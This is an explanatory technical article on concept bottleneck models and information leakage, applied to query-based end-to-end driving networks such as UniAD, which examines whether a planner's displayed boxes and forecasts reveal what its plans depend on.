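# Concept bottleneck models and information leakage in driving networks

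## What are concept bottleneck models and query-based driving networks?

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that takes in camera images and returns the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Many also produce a readable picture of the scene, with boxes around other road users, lane lines, and forecasts of who will move where. Suppose a car with such a network approaches a crossing, its display shows a correctly placed box around a pedestrian at the kerb, and the car slows down. A passenger or an accident investigator may want to know whether the pedestrian influenced the planned path, but they cannot tell from the box. The car may have slowed for the pedestrian, for a red light further on, or because drivers in the training data usually slow at that kind of crossing, and the display could look the same in each case.

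Image classification researchers have studied a closely related problem in concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A CBM first predicts a list of human-named concepts, then computes its final answer from those predictions. The idea goes back to at least 2009, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it for modern deep networks and named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

### Predicting the concepts first

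One of their examples is grading knee arthritis from x-rays. Radiologists had given each x-ray a severity grade and scored ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An ordinary network predicts the grade y directly from the pixels x. In a CBM, an encoder g turns the x-ray into ten numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each sign, and a predictor f turns those numbers into a grade, ŷ = f(ĉ). The predictor never receives the x-ray, so the x-ray can affect the predicted grade only through those ten numbers.

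Training uses two measures of error. The concept loss L_C compares the predicted signs with the radiologists' scores c, and the task loss L_Y compares the predicted grade with the true one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- Independent training fits the two parts separately on true data: g minimises L_C(g(x), c) and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). The predictor meets predicted signs, with their mistakes, only once the model is in use.
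- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f on what g actually produces, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c). The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network.

Only joint training lets the task loss change the encoder and, through it, the concept values. Koh and colleagues also ran a bird-recognition task with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Yet all three CBMs predicted the attributes about equally well, with errors between 3.1% and 3.4%. One way a model can improve its answers without predicting concepts more accurately is information leakage, in which a concept's representation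 holds information that the concept's true value does not contain. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that training can reward leakage because it improves the answer while the concept predictions stay accurate.

### Changing a concept by hand

Bottlenecks are attractive in practice because a person can change a concept and see how the answer changes. An intervention sets an intermediate value by hand and recomputes everything that depends on it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she replaces the predicted value ĉ_j with the correct one, c_j, and f returns a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this using the recorded scores instead of a live radiologist. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten signs cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from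 above 0.4 to about 0.3.

A model's intervenability is how much correct concept values improve its final answer, and it depends on training. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten signs were correct, which makes sense because its predictor had learned from correct signs. But the error of a joint model with a very small λ rose slightly when it received the correct values. Its predictor had adapted to ten numbers that no longer closely matched the signs they were named after.

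An intervention of this kind changes a value inside the network, not the world outside it. Even if swelling predicts arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling value could still improve the predicted grade. The equivalent experiment for the pedestrian at the kerb would remove the pedestrian from the intermediate layer but leave the camera image unchanged. If the plan then changed, that would show it had depended on the layer's representation of the pedestrian.

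That experiment needs a path from the concept to the answer, and some designs lack a clean one. In a multitask network, one branch predicts the concepts and another predicts the answer, both from the same internal features, so editing the concepts cannot change the answer. Yet on the bird task the multitask network was the most accurate model that Koh and colleagues trained, with an error rate of 16.2%. Good predictions of both the concepts and the answer therefore don't show that the answer depends on the concepts. In other designs, the predictor receives the concepts plus a bypass, a path that carries input information around the concept layer. If someone edits out the bone spur, the predictor may still recover it from the bypass.

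The same caution applies to a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to an ordinary bird classifier and recovered the attributes with about 9% error. Even a perfect probe would not have let them change one attribute alone and see whether the species prediction changed.

### When each concept is a vector

The ten numbers in the knee model can carry very little information. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish hard concepts, which the model rounds to "true" or "false", from soft ones, which it leaves as probabilities. A soft concept can carry more information than a yes or no, and later models allow still more by giving each concept a list of numbers.

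Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out a general form that covers all of these. The encoder g maps the input to k vectors, ĉ_1 to ĉ_k, each with m numbers. A scoring function s turns the vectors into readable values p̂_1 to p̂_k between 0 and 1, where p̂_i estimates the probability that concept i is present. The predictor f takes the vectors. Training applies the concept loss to the scores and the task loss to the answer:

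p̂ = s(g(x)), ŷ = f(g(x)).

With m = 1 and a scoring function that passes each number through unchanged, this is the simple soft CBM again.

When m is larger than one, the person sees the score p̂_i, while the predictor receives the vector ĉ_i. Many different vectors yield the same score, so two x-rays can both show "bone spur: 0.9" and still give the predictor quite different vectors for that concept. The concept loss constrains the vector only through its effect on the score.

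It is also less obvious how to intervene, because setting concept i to a value v requires a vector whose score is v. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this vector as s_i⁻¹(v) when the scoring function has an inverse. If many vectors have that score, the designer must choose one. In concept embedding models, which Parisini and colleagues examine in detail, the network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. An intervention sets that probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But both vectors come from the input image and can contain any other information the encoder put in them.

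### From cameras to waypoints

Query-based driving networks have much the same arrangement on a larger scale. An influential example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. An image network extracts features from the view of each camera around the car, and an encoder merges them into a grid that represents the scene from above. Each cell holds a learned vector, and these vectors are called BEV (bird's-eye view) features. According to the paper's supplement, the grid has 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers in each, or about ten million unnamed numbers per moment.

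Query-based driving networks use latent queries, which are learned vectors that each stand for one thing, such as another road user, a piece of the map or the car itself (the ego vehicle). UniAD starts with 900 object queries, 300 map queries and one query for the ego vehicle. The queries take information from the grid through attention, which weighs other vectors by their relevance to the query and mixes their content into it. After several rounds of attention, one query may represent the pedestrian at the kerb. If the pedestrian is still there in the next frame, the query carries over, so it can hold some history as well as a position.

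An output head is a small network that computes a readable result from these vectors. One head turns the pedestrian's query into a class score and a box. Other heads produce map regions, several possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds, and an occupancy grid, which marks the cells where something is likely to be at each future moment. These results are all decoded outputs, which are what a display can show.

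Training penalizes the network for differences between its decoded outputs and human annotations. These auxiliary losses serve as the concept loss. Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then trained all modules together, including planning, for another twenty. In CBM terms, the second stage is joint training, because an error in the plan can alter the queries from which the boxes are decoded. Adding all the extra tasks reduced the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's from 1.13 m to 1.00 m, and the collision rate from 0.77% to 0.43%. This is good evidence that learning to detect and forecast improves planning in general, but an average over a test set cannot show whether a given plan depended on a given box.

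The planner comes last. In UniAD, it combines the ego query with a learned vector for the navigation command (left, right or straight on), uses the result to attend to the BEV features, and decodes six waypoints, half a second apart. A final step moves the waypoints away from areas predicted to be occupied.

| Generalized CBM | Query-based driving network |
|---|---|
| input x | camera images |
| concept vector ĉ_i | latent query |
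| scoring function s | output head |
| readable value p̂_i | decoded output |
| predictor f | planner |
| concept loss | auxiliary losses |

A strict CBM gives its predictor only the concept vectors, whereas UniAD's planner also uses the unnamed grid. The answer to the pedestrian question therefore depends on everything the planner receives from the rest of the network, and this interface varies between designs. *BEVCast* (2026) lists successors that pass on vectors for agents and map elements, sparse object representations, or a scene compressed into 16 vectors. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) uses an object decoder only to improve the BEV features during training, and its planner runs independently of the decoder. As in the multitask design, editing the decoder's boxes would not change the plan.

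### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers usually infer what a planner uses by changing some part of it and measuring how well it drives, so the way they score driving matters. In an open-loop test, the network receives a recorded drive and proposes a path, which the evaluator compares with what the human driver did. The plan never moves the car, and the next image always comes from the recording. These tests usually use nuScenes, a collection of real drives with annotated objects. Researchers report the L2 error, which is the distance in metres between planned and human positions up to three seconds ahead, and the collision rate, which is the share of plans that would hit another road user.

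L2 errors are comparable only when they are calculated under the same definition. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) scored the same UniAD planner at 0.947 m under one common definition and 0.648 m under another, which also averages over the earlier moments.

In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planned path and generates the next input from the new position, so a small error can grow into a crash. The nuPlan benchmark gives the planner true object positions and a map. HUGSIM instead renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts other cars, some of which block the ego vehicle or steer at it. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. In Look's runs, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and crashed in two thirds of the scenarios.

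The two kinds of test can rank planners differently. Of sixteen hand-written planners that Look tried, the one closest to the human path on nuScenes (0.735 m) scored 34.9 on HUGSIM, while another with a larger open-loop error (0.871 m) scored 41.8. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) notes how widely the field relies on nuScenes for open-loop scores, and *AutoE2E* (2026) points to repeated findings that shortcuts can earn high scores without real driving competence. One shortcut is to continue the car's present motion. In Look's comparison, a small network that uses the ego vehicle's speed and movement reaches an error of 0.35 m, about half of UniAD's under the same definition. A planner can therefore closely match the human driver on a recording without taking the pedestrian at the kerb into account.

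## How does unlabeled information pass through a concept layer?

Even a planner that receives nothing except named concepts may take more from them than their names describe. An invented example with a single concept, "pedestrian present", shows how. Suppose half of all scenes contain a pedestrian at the kerb, and half of those pedestrians are about to step into the road. The right plan is to brake for the ones who will step out and to drive on in every other scene. The encoder produces these scores:

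| Scene | Share of scenes | True value | Score | Right plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian who will step out | 25% | 1 | 0.95 | brake |
| Pedestrian who will stay put | 25% | 1 | 0.75 | drive on |
| No pedestrian | 50% | 0 | 0.05 | drive on |

If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the network detects pedestrians with 100% accuracy. A planner that brakes whenever the score is above 0.85 is also right every time. But the true value of the concept is 1 for both kinds of pedestrian, so the planner could not use that value to decide which to brake for. It relies instead on the difference between scores of 0.75 and 0.95, which a display that draws a box for any score above 0.5 would not show. This is task leakage, meaning leaked information about the final answer.

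Rounding the scores to 1 and 0 removes the gap, and the best possible planner is then right in only 75% of scenes. If it brakes for every pedestrian, it is wrong whenever one stays put, and if it never brakes, it is wrong whenever one steps out. Knowing whether a pedestrian is present doesn't increase the share of scenes in which the planner is right.

An intervention on the original planner has a similar result. Replacing the three scores with the true values 1, 1 and 0 puts every pedestrian above the 0.85 threshold, so the car brakes for all of them. Accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, even though the planner received correct concepts.

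### The exact size of a score

An encoder can produce scores like these without any training on when to brake. People who are about to step into the road may stand closer to it and in clearer view, so an ordinary pedestrian detector could give them higher scores.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this effect with handwritten digits. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images from which they had removed every 4 and 5, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell from the encoder's two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Concepts that never vary contain no information, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

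A classifier's score depends on how far an image lies from the decision boundary, where "no" turns into "yes". All the digits were on the "no" side but at different distances from the boundary, and the scores preserved those differences. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

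Lockhart and colleagues illustrated the same effect in two dimensions with four clusters of points, two above a dividing line and two below it. The concept is which side of the line a point is on. The task label alternates from the lowest cluster to the highest, so each side contains one cluster of each label and the concept is useless for the task. But a soft score also reflects a point's distance from the line, so it puts the four clusters in order. A simple classifier that compared each point with its three nearest neighbours reached 85.6% accuracy from the soft scores and 49.5% from the rounded ones. On the digit task, the same comparison gave 67.3% and 50.5%.

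Leakage can also make relevant concepts look more useful than they are. In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict the answer with 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts, but with 95.9% accuracy from the predicted ones. The encoder had barely rearranged the input data, so the second network could still use most of the original information. When they changed only the encoder's output function, limiting each output to the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. A CBM's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how much its concepts matter for the task, since it also depends on design details unrelated to the concepts.

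### Joint training makes leakage pay

Leakage was a by-product in the digit experiment, because the encoder never saw the odd-or-even labels. But in joint training, the task loss shapes the concept scores directly. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the consequences on the knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. For each of the ten clinical signs, they trained models with only that sign in the concept layer and compared the results with a predictor that received the sign's true value. The table gives the error (RMSE) in the predicted arthritis grade.

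| Model | One sign, range over the ten | All ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one sign as with all ten. Some signs are weak predictors of the grade. Predicting it from their true values gave an error of 0.80, but the joint models built on the same signs had errors of 0.44 and 0.47. The number labelled with one sign's name must have held a good deal of information about overall severity.

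Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models similar to the true values, but those models had a lower error for nine of the ten signs, by up to 0.09. One would expect a small advantage like this if the size of a score leaks information even without joint training.

The pedestrian example can be used to calculate when leakage lowers the total loss. A common concept loss for yes-or-no concepts is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a score p when the concept is present. The loss is 0.29 for a score of 0.75 and 0.05 for a score of 0.95. Raising every pedestrian's score to 0.95 would affect a quarter of all scenes, so it would reduce the average concept loss by about 0.06. But the planner could then do no better than assign even odds to braking for each pedestrian. If the task loss is also cross-entropy, its average would rise from near zero to about 0.35. Under joint training, the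 leaky scores therefore give the lower total loss unless λ is above roughly six.

A larger λ may not solve the problem either. If the planner can distinguish 0.95 from 0.94, those scores would separate the two kinds of pedestrian just as well while adding less than a twentieth as much concept loss. Parisini and colleagues found a similar limit in trained models. Leakage fell as they increased λ but levelled off above zero, and beyond a λ of about 10 the models began to learn the task poorly or to leak more again.

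Leakage helps a model most when the named concepts lack information the task requires, a condition called concept incompleteness. In the pedestrian example, the missing concept is "will step out". Mahinpei and colleagues built a similar case in which the task was to say whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. They trained a joint CBM on only two of the concepts. Knowing two of the values allows at most 75% accuracy, because the third decides the answer whenever the first two disagree.

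AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that received the two true concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while the CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, so the encoder had spread the missing information over both. Giving the model a spare, unlabelled number to hold the third concept didn't reliably help. Across repeated runs, that number held the third concept in only some runs and sometimes picked up information about the other two.

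A predictor that is too simple for the task can also cause leakage. For example, a weighted sum of two signs cannot express the rule "exactly one of these signs is present". In joint training, the encoder can compensate by building the rule's result into the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts from the list, and in 7 of 9 when they used a linear predictor for a non-linear task.

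### Concepts predicted from other concepts

Real concepts tend to occur together, so an encoder can often get one right by recognising another. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether concept predictions depend on the part of the image that the concept describes. They first used artificial pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, varied independently so that no shape could be predicted from the others. Their networks identified every shape correctly. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes outside a shape's region, they shifted its score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven-layer networks, the shift was above 0.9.

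That search finds the worst case, and it may produce pictures that no camera would record. Simply masking other shapes moved the scores of a seven-layer network by only about 0.05. The results on bird photographs are more troubling, because masking alone revealed the problem. Blacking out the body part that a concept describes changed that concept's score by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by almost as much, 0.107. In one picture the network still predicted "tail colour" with the tail covered, and Raman and colleagues conclude that such models infer the colour from the head or body. On photographs of everyday scenes the gap was wider, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095.

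The bird data encourage this shortcut because all training images of a species carry the same attribute labels, as Margeloiu and colleagues note in their appendix. A network that recognises the species can predict all 112 attributes without detecting each one, which reverses the order in which a CBM is supposed to work. Their saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect an output, highlighted the entire bird for "wing pattern". They warned that such maps may not suit concept models, so the masking experiment is the stronger evidence.

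Raman and colleagues also prove that accurate concept predictions are possible without looking at the concept itself. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their values can serve as cues for another concept. Each cue occurs with probability at least β, and when it occurs it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the cues has an error of at most

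α + (1 − β)^s.

Five cues that each occur in half of all images and are right 95% of the time would give an error of about 8% at most. About 3 percentage points of that are the chance that no cue occurs, which is this small only if the cues occur more or less independently. In a driving network, a zebra crossing could serve as a cue for "pedestrian present", and the concept's score might then stay high after someone erased the pedestrian from the image.

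Raman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage because it concerns which pixels determine a concept score, not what information the score gives the predictor. But it can lead to leakage. Suppose head and tail colour match in 90% of birds. The true tail colour then gives some information about head colour, which is not leakage. If the "tail" score also follows the head in the remaining 10%, it gives more information about head colour than the true tail colour could. The excess is inter-concept leakage, which is information about one concept carried in the representation of another beyond what their true values share.

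This kind of leakage can also arise when the concepts are unrelated. In the three-concept experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained one model on all three concepts. Each score predicted its own concept almost perfectly but also predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no leakage. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this overlap may help a model during training, because the predictor can still recover a concept from the other scores when that concept's score is wrong.

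### Wide vectors behind clean scores

When each concept is represented by a whole vector, its readable score can look clean even though the vector leaks information. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between a network's internal dimensions and aligns some of them with named concepts. They used images of the digits 1 to 6 and aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2". Each dimension was a small grid of numbers, which the standard purity checks reduce to a single value. The model passed those checks, but a small network given the full grid from any one dimension could recognise a 1, a 2 or a 3 with over 95% accuracy.

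In concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues found that each concept's vectors clustered by the final answer. As they increased λ, the leaked information disappeared from the probabilities, while the vectors held increasing information about other concepts. They also cite an earlier test on the bird data in which removing up to 90% of the attributes left species accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that the named concepts don't explain much of the model's success.

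Interventions can also improve these models' answers for the wrong reason. Training often includes random interventions, and on two of five datasets Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's correct value held more information about the final answer than the vector for its incorrect value. When correcting a concept improves the answer, part of the improvement might therefore come from selecting the more informative vector, rather than from the predictor using the concept as a person would understand it.

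In a driving network, a box and a class score constrain a latent query as loosely as a displayed probability constrains a concept vector.

### Why accurate concepts do not rule leakage out

When Koh and colleagues introduced CBMs, they wrote that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". This is true of the network's connections, but it doesn't limit what information they carry. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary concept training doesn't impose such a limit either.

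Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_j be the true value of a concept, Z_j its representation in the network, and X the input image. Training on concept labels increases I(Z_j; C_j), so that the concept can be recovered from its representation. In statistical terms, this makes the representation sufficient. It would also be minimal if it contained nothing else about the image, which would require

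I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0.

Once the true concept is known, the representation should contain no further information about the image. The standard concept loss has no term that enforces this, so Z_j could even hold a copy of the entire image and still allow perfect concept predictions. The pedestrian scores fail the condition because, even when a pedestrian is known to be present, a score of 0.95 or 0.75 can still be used to tell whether that person will step out.

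Almudévar and colleagues tested this on two sets of artificial images, where they controlled every property and all models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. In one set, Shapes3D, the orientation of the scene was not on the concept list and was irrelevant to the task, but the CBM's representation still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. A concept layer can therefore retain information that is neither part of the concepts nor needed for the task.

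The title of their paper overstates the results. On the same images, an ordinary network, without concepts, removed 42.7% of the uncertainty about orientation, so concept training did discard some irrelevant information, although nothing in the loss required it. There was no such benefit on bird photographs, where the CBM and the ordinary network each removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about attributes missing from the concept list.

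Parisini and colleagues showed that accuracy can miss leakage. They trained two soft CBMs on Shapes3D, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, and both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the λ = 0.1 model remained perfect, while the λ = 0.01 model lost 67 percentage points of accuracy. Concept and task accuracy could not distinguish the models before the replacement, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls on.

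### What binary concepts still let through

Much leakage depends on the exact size of a score, so an obvious response is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. Lockhart and colleagues hold that this prevents leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues say that models that also train the encoder and the predictor independently have no leakage by definition. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, citing an experiment from the appendix of Mahinpei and colleagues' paper.

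In that experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images with random planes and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With one such concept, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 56% accuracy from the binary labels and 59% from soft scores. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78% and 92%. Each binary label carries very little information about an image, but 100 of them together can narrow down the image considerably, even if none of the concepts is about the task.

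Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The true value of each random concept contained some information about the image, so under a strict definition nothing leaked from the binary labels. But someone who looked only at the concepts' names would still misjudge what the predictor was using. Together, many accurate binary concepts can identify a scene in ways that no single name suggests.

Binary predictions can also leak information through their errors. In the pedestrian example, the encoder could output 0 for pedestrians who will stay put. A planner that brakes whenever it receives a 1 would then be right every time, but concept accuracy would drop to 75%, so the leak would be visible. A leak would be harder to spot in a long list of concepts. An error rate of 3% across 112 bird attributes means three or four wrong attributes per image, and which ones are wrong could carry information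 about the species. Independent training does not reward the encoder for putting information in its errors. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in the independently trained binary models they measured.

How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is reduced depends on the concept list. On the two artificial datasets, Almudévar and colleagues chose concepts that carried little information about the task. Ordinary CBMs still reached about 100% task accuracy, while two variants that round their concepts reached only 24% and 30%, so most of the ordinary models' success must have come from information outside the concepts. On the bird data, where the concepts describe the species well, the same variants lost only two to four percentage points. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes part of the accuracy lost in independent training to the separation itself,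 which prevents the encoder and the predictor from adapting to each other. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping when the concept list is incomplete.

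## What does a driving planner read besides its decoded outputs?

The readable outputs of a driving network are also an incomplete list of concepts. In the 2023 version of UniAD, they cover other road users, the paths those road users may take, the space they will occupy, and four kinds of map element (lanes, dividers, pedestrian crossings and the drivable area), but not the colour of traffic lights. If UniAD slowed for a red light beyond the pedestrian at the kerb, its display could not show that the light was the reason. Information about the light would have reached the planner through vectors that no output head decodes.

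If a driving network is compared to a CBM, its queries are the concept vectors and its planner is the final predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga writes a predictor with a bypass as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ stands for the concept vectors and ψ(x) for any other representation of the input. In a driving network, ψ(x) can include BEV features, the car's own speed and the route command. The displayed outputs can therefore omit information the planner uses, either because a query contains more than the box decoded from it or because the information bypassed the queries. A displayed output may also come from a side branch that doesn't feed the planner.

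### How a pedestrian can influence UniAD's plan

Suppose an object query has detected the pedestrian in the BEV features. The display shows the box decoded from this query, but Hu and colleagues' network passes the query itself, a vector of 256 numbers, to the next module.

That module forecasts motion using three layers. In each layer, every road user's query takes in information from other road users, map elements, and the BEV features around the endpoint of its predicted path. The ego query goes through the same layers as if the car were one more road user, so the pedestrian's query can change it here.

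The planner takes the ego query from both before and after motion forecasting, the route command, and the BEV features. It does not receive the pedestrian's own query. Whatever that query contributed is already mixed into the ego query, along with contributions from other road users and lanes.

The ego query is a poor match for a concept in a CBM. A concept describes the input, but the ego query's readable output is a forecast of the car's own path, which Hu and colleagues describe as a coarse estimate of the plan.

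Some decoded values return to the network. Hu and colleagues explain in their supplement that the motion module uses each road user's position and heading to place a set of typical paths around it. The occupancy module also uses the position. The class score determines whether a query goes forward. A newly detected object needs a score of 0.4, and the network drops a tracked object once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. Editing a box's position might therefore affect the plan if the change is made before the motion module uses it, but editing the copy on the screen cannot. Hu and colleagues do not describe any later module using the box's length, width or height.

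Decoded occupancy has a more direct role. The planner's waypoints τ̂ are only a proposal, and a final step searches for the path τ with the lowest value of

λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs · Σ_t D(τ_t, Ô_t).

The first term keeps the path close to the proposal. In the second, Ô_t is the predicted occupancy grid at moment t, and D adds a penalty for every occupied cell within five metres of the waypoint τ_t. The penalty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, so a cell one metre away counts about 55 times as much as a cell three metres away. The first term has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 5. Erasing the pedestrian from the occupancy grid could therefore move the path only if the path passes close to her.

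Adding this step lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. It also increased the one-second waypoint's error, measured against the human driver's position, from 0.44 m to 0.54 m. Since the step runs only after training, the comparison should isolate the effect of the decoded occupancy on a finished plan.

### What other planners receive

*VLP* (2024) lists modules for detection, mapping, forecasting and planning in the network from *VAD* (2023), but none for occupancy. The network's ego query takes information directly from the queries for road users and map elements. Decoded forecasts and map lines act as constraints during training, penalising plans that come too close to another road user or cross the edge of the road. They affect the planner's weights but don't correct individual plans on the road, whereas UniAD's occupancy grid does.

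*SparseDrive* (2024) does not use a BEV grid, and its queries take information from the camera features instead. According to *Divide and Merge* (2025), SparseDrive builds its ego query from the front camera image and an estimate of the car's previous motion, so the ego query contains image information that has not passed through any object or map query. SparseDrive computes forecasts and candidate plans in parallel, then lowers the scores of candidates that would collide with a forecast trajectory.

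*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) presents CLAP-AD, a more recent planning module that can replace UniAD's and divides its inputs by purpose. One part computes a path from the ego queries, the route command and a target point further along the route. Another part scores a range of speeds along that path. Its collision branch receives the queries for moving road users, while separate branches receive the queries for traffic lights and stop signs. The planner can use a speed only if all three scores pass a threshold, and the car brakes if no speed passes.

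| Network | Learned vectors the planner uses | Other inputs | Role of decoded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | ego query, BEV features | route command | occupancy adjusts the finished plan |
| VAD | ego, agent and map queries | route command | forecasts and map lines constrain training |
| SparseDrive | ego, agent and map queries | route command, estimated ego motion | forecasts help to select a plan |
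| CLAP-AD on UniAD | ego, agent, traffic-light and stop-sign queries | route command, target point | the planned path enters the speed branches |

CLAP-AD's scores would help explain why the car slowed near the crossing by showing whether higher speeds had failed on collisions or on the traffic light. But the collision branch receives whole queries. If the cars ahead are braking for a red light, their queries may contain evidence of the light, and that evidence may affect the collision score.

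A planner's inputs also depend on the network around it. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attached CLAP-AD to TFv6, which uses both cameras and laser scans, CLAP-AD received a dense grid of bird's-eye-view (BEV) features instead of separate object and motion queries.

### More in a query than in its box

Hu and colleagues chose queries over boxes because queries draw on a wider part of the scene and can reduce the effect of earlier errors. If the detector places a pedestrian half a metre too far from the road, a planner that receives only the box cannot detect the error. A query may still contain signs that the detector was uncertain about the position. The extra information that CBM researchers try to remove is therefore part of what makes a query useful to a driving network.

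Later designs extend this to future vectors. *SparseWorld* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the vectors for road users and map elements will develop, and its planner interacts with the predicted vectors. A forecast on the display would again be only one readable result computed from them.

Counting numbers does not reliably measure the surplus. UniAD's query has 256 numbers and a box has seven (three coordinates, three dimensions and a heading), but the query does not necessarily contain about 37 times as much information. UniAD's occupancy module, for example, computes a separate grid of 200 by 200 cells for each road user at each moment, so the pedestrian has 40,000 decoded values per moment. The module gets them by combining a 256-number vector for the pedestrian with features of the whole scene. If those scene features stay fixed, the 40,000 values cannot contain more information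 about her than the 256 numbers did, because a fixed calculation cannot add information.

The 256 numbers might also repeat one another. If they were all functions of the seven box values, the query would have no surplus. But even a single number can contain a surplus, as the scores of 0.75 and 0.95 did in the earlier example. A suitable measure of the surplus is the conditional mutual information I(Q; X | B), which is how much information the query Q adds about the input X once the decoded outputs B are known. Even a large value would not show whether the planner uses that information.

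*Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a network that compresses dense BEV features into a small set of learned queries before planning, and reports gains in both speed and driving performance. Most of the numbers in a BEV grid may therefore be unnecessary for planning, at least on the benchmarks used. However, the queries are no easier to interpret than the dense features, because the network learns what each query represents.

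### Paths around the queries

BEV features are the largest bypass in UniAD. Hu and colleagues show two consecutive frames of a scene in which the tracker misses a car approaching an intersection at high speed until the second frame, and misses a stationary car in both. Yet the planner attends strongly to the BEV features at the positions of both cars. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, since the planner may still respond to a car that the tracker has missed.

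For someone who relies on the display, the same scene is a warning that the plan may respond to a car even when the display shows no box around it. The evidence is limited because it is a selected example and a map of attention weights. Espinosa Zarlenga cites several studies in which such weights did not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. The attention map shows that information from those positions could reach the planner, but not that it changed the waypoints.

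Researchers can roughly estimate how much this bypass helps with an ablation, which means training versions of the network with and without it. When Hu and colleagues let the planner attend to BEV features, the collision rate fell from 0.56% to 0.35% at one second and from 1.64% to 1.58% at three seconds, but the plans' error relative to the human path at three seconds rose slightly, from 1.71 m to 1.81 m. The bypass thus seems to help mainly with avoiding collisions in the near term, although averages over two trained networks don't show whether any single plan relied on it.

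UniAD's training partly keeps task leakage out of the BEV grid. During the second stage, Hu and colleagues freeze the image network and the encoder that produces the BEV features, so planning errors can change the queries but not the grid. The grid can still contain much information that no output shows, because training for detection, tracking and mapping doesn't require the encoder to discard everything else. A frozen digit encoder similarly kept information about whether digits were odd or even.

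Every planner needs a route command, which bypasses the decoded outputs. At a junction, the same pedestrians, cars and lanes require different plans depending on whether the car should turn or go straight. Hu and colleagues show UniAD's path changing considerably between two consecutive frames with different commands. A change of plan at a junction may therefore be unrelated to any bounding box that appeared at the same time.

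### Outputs on a side branch

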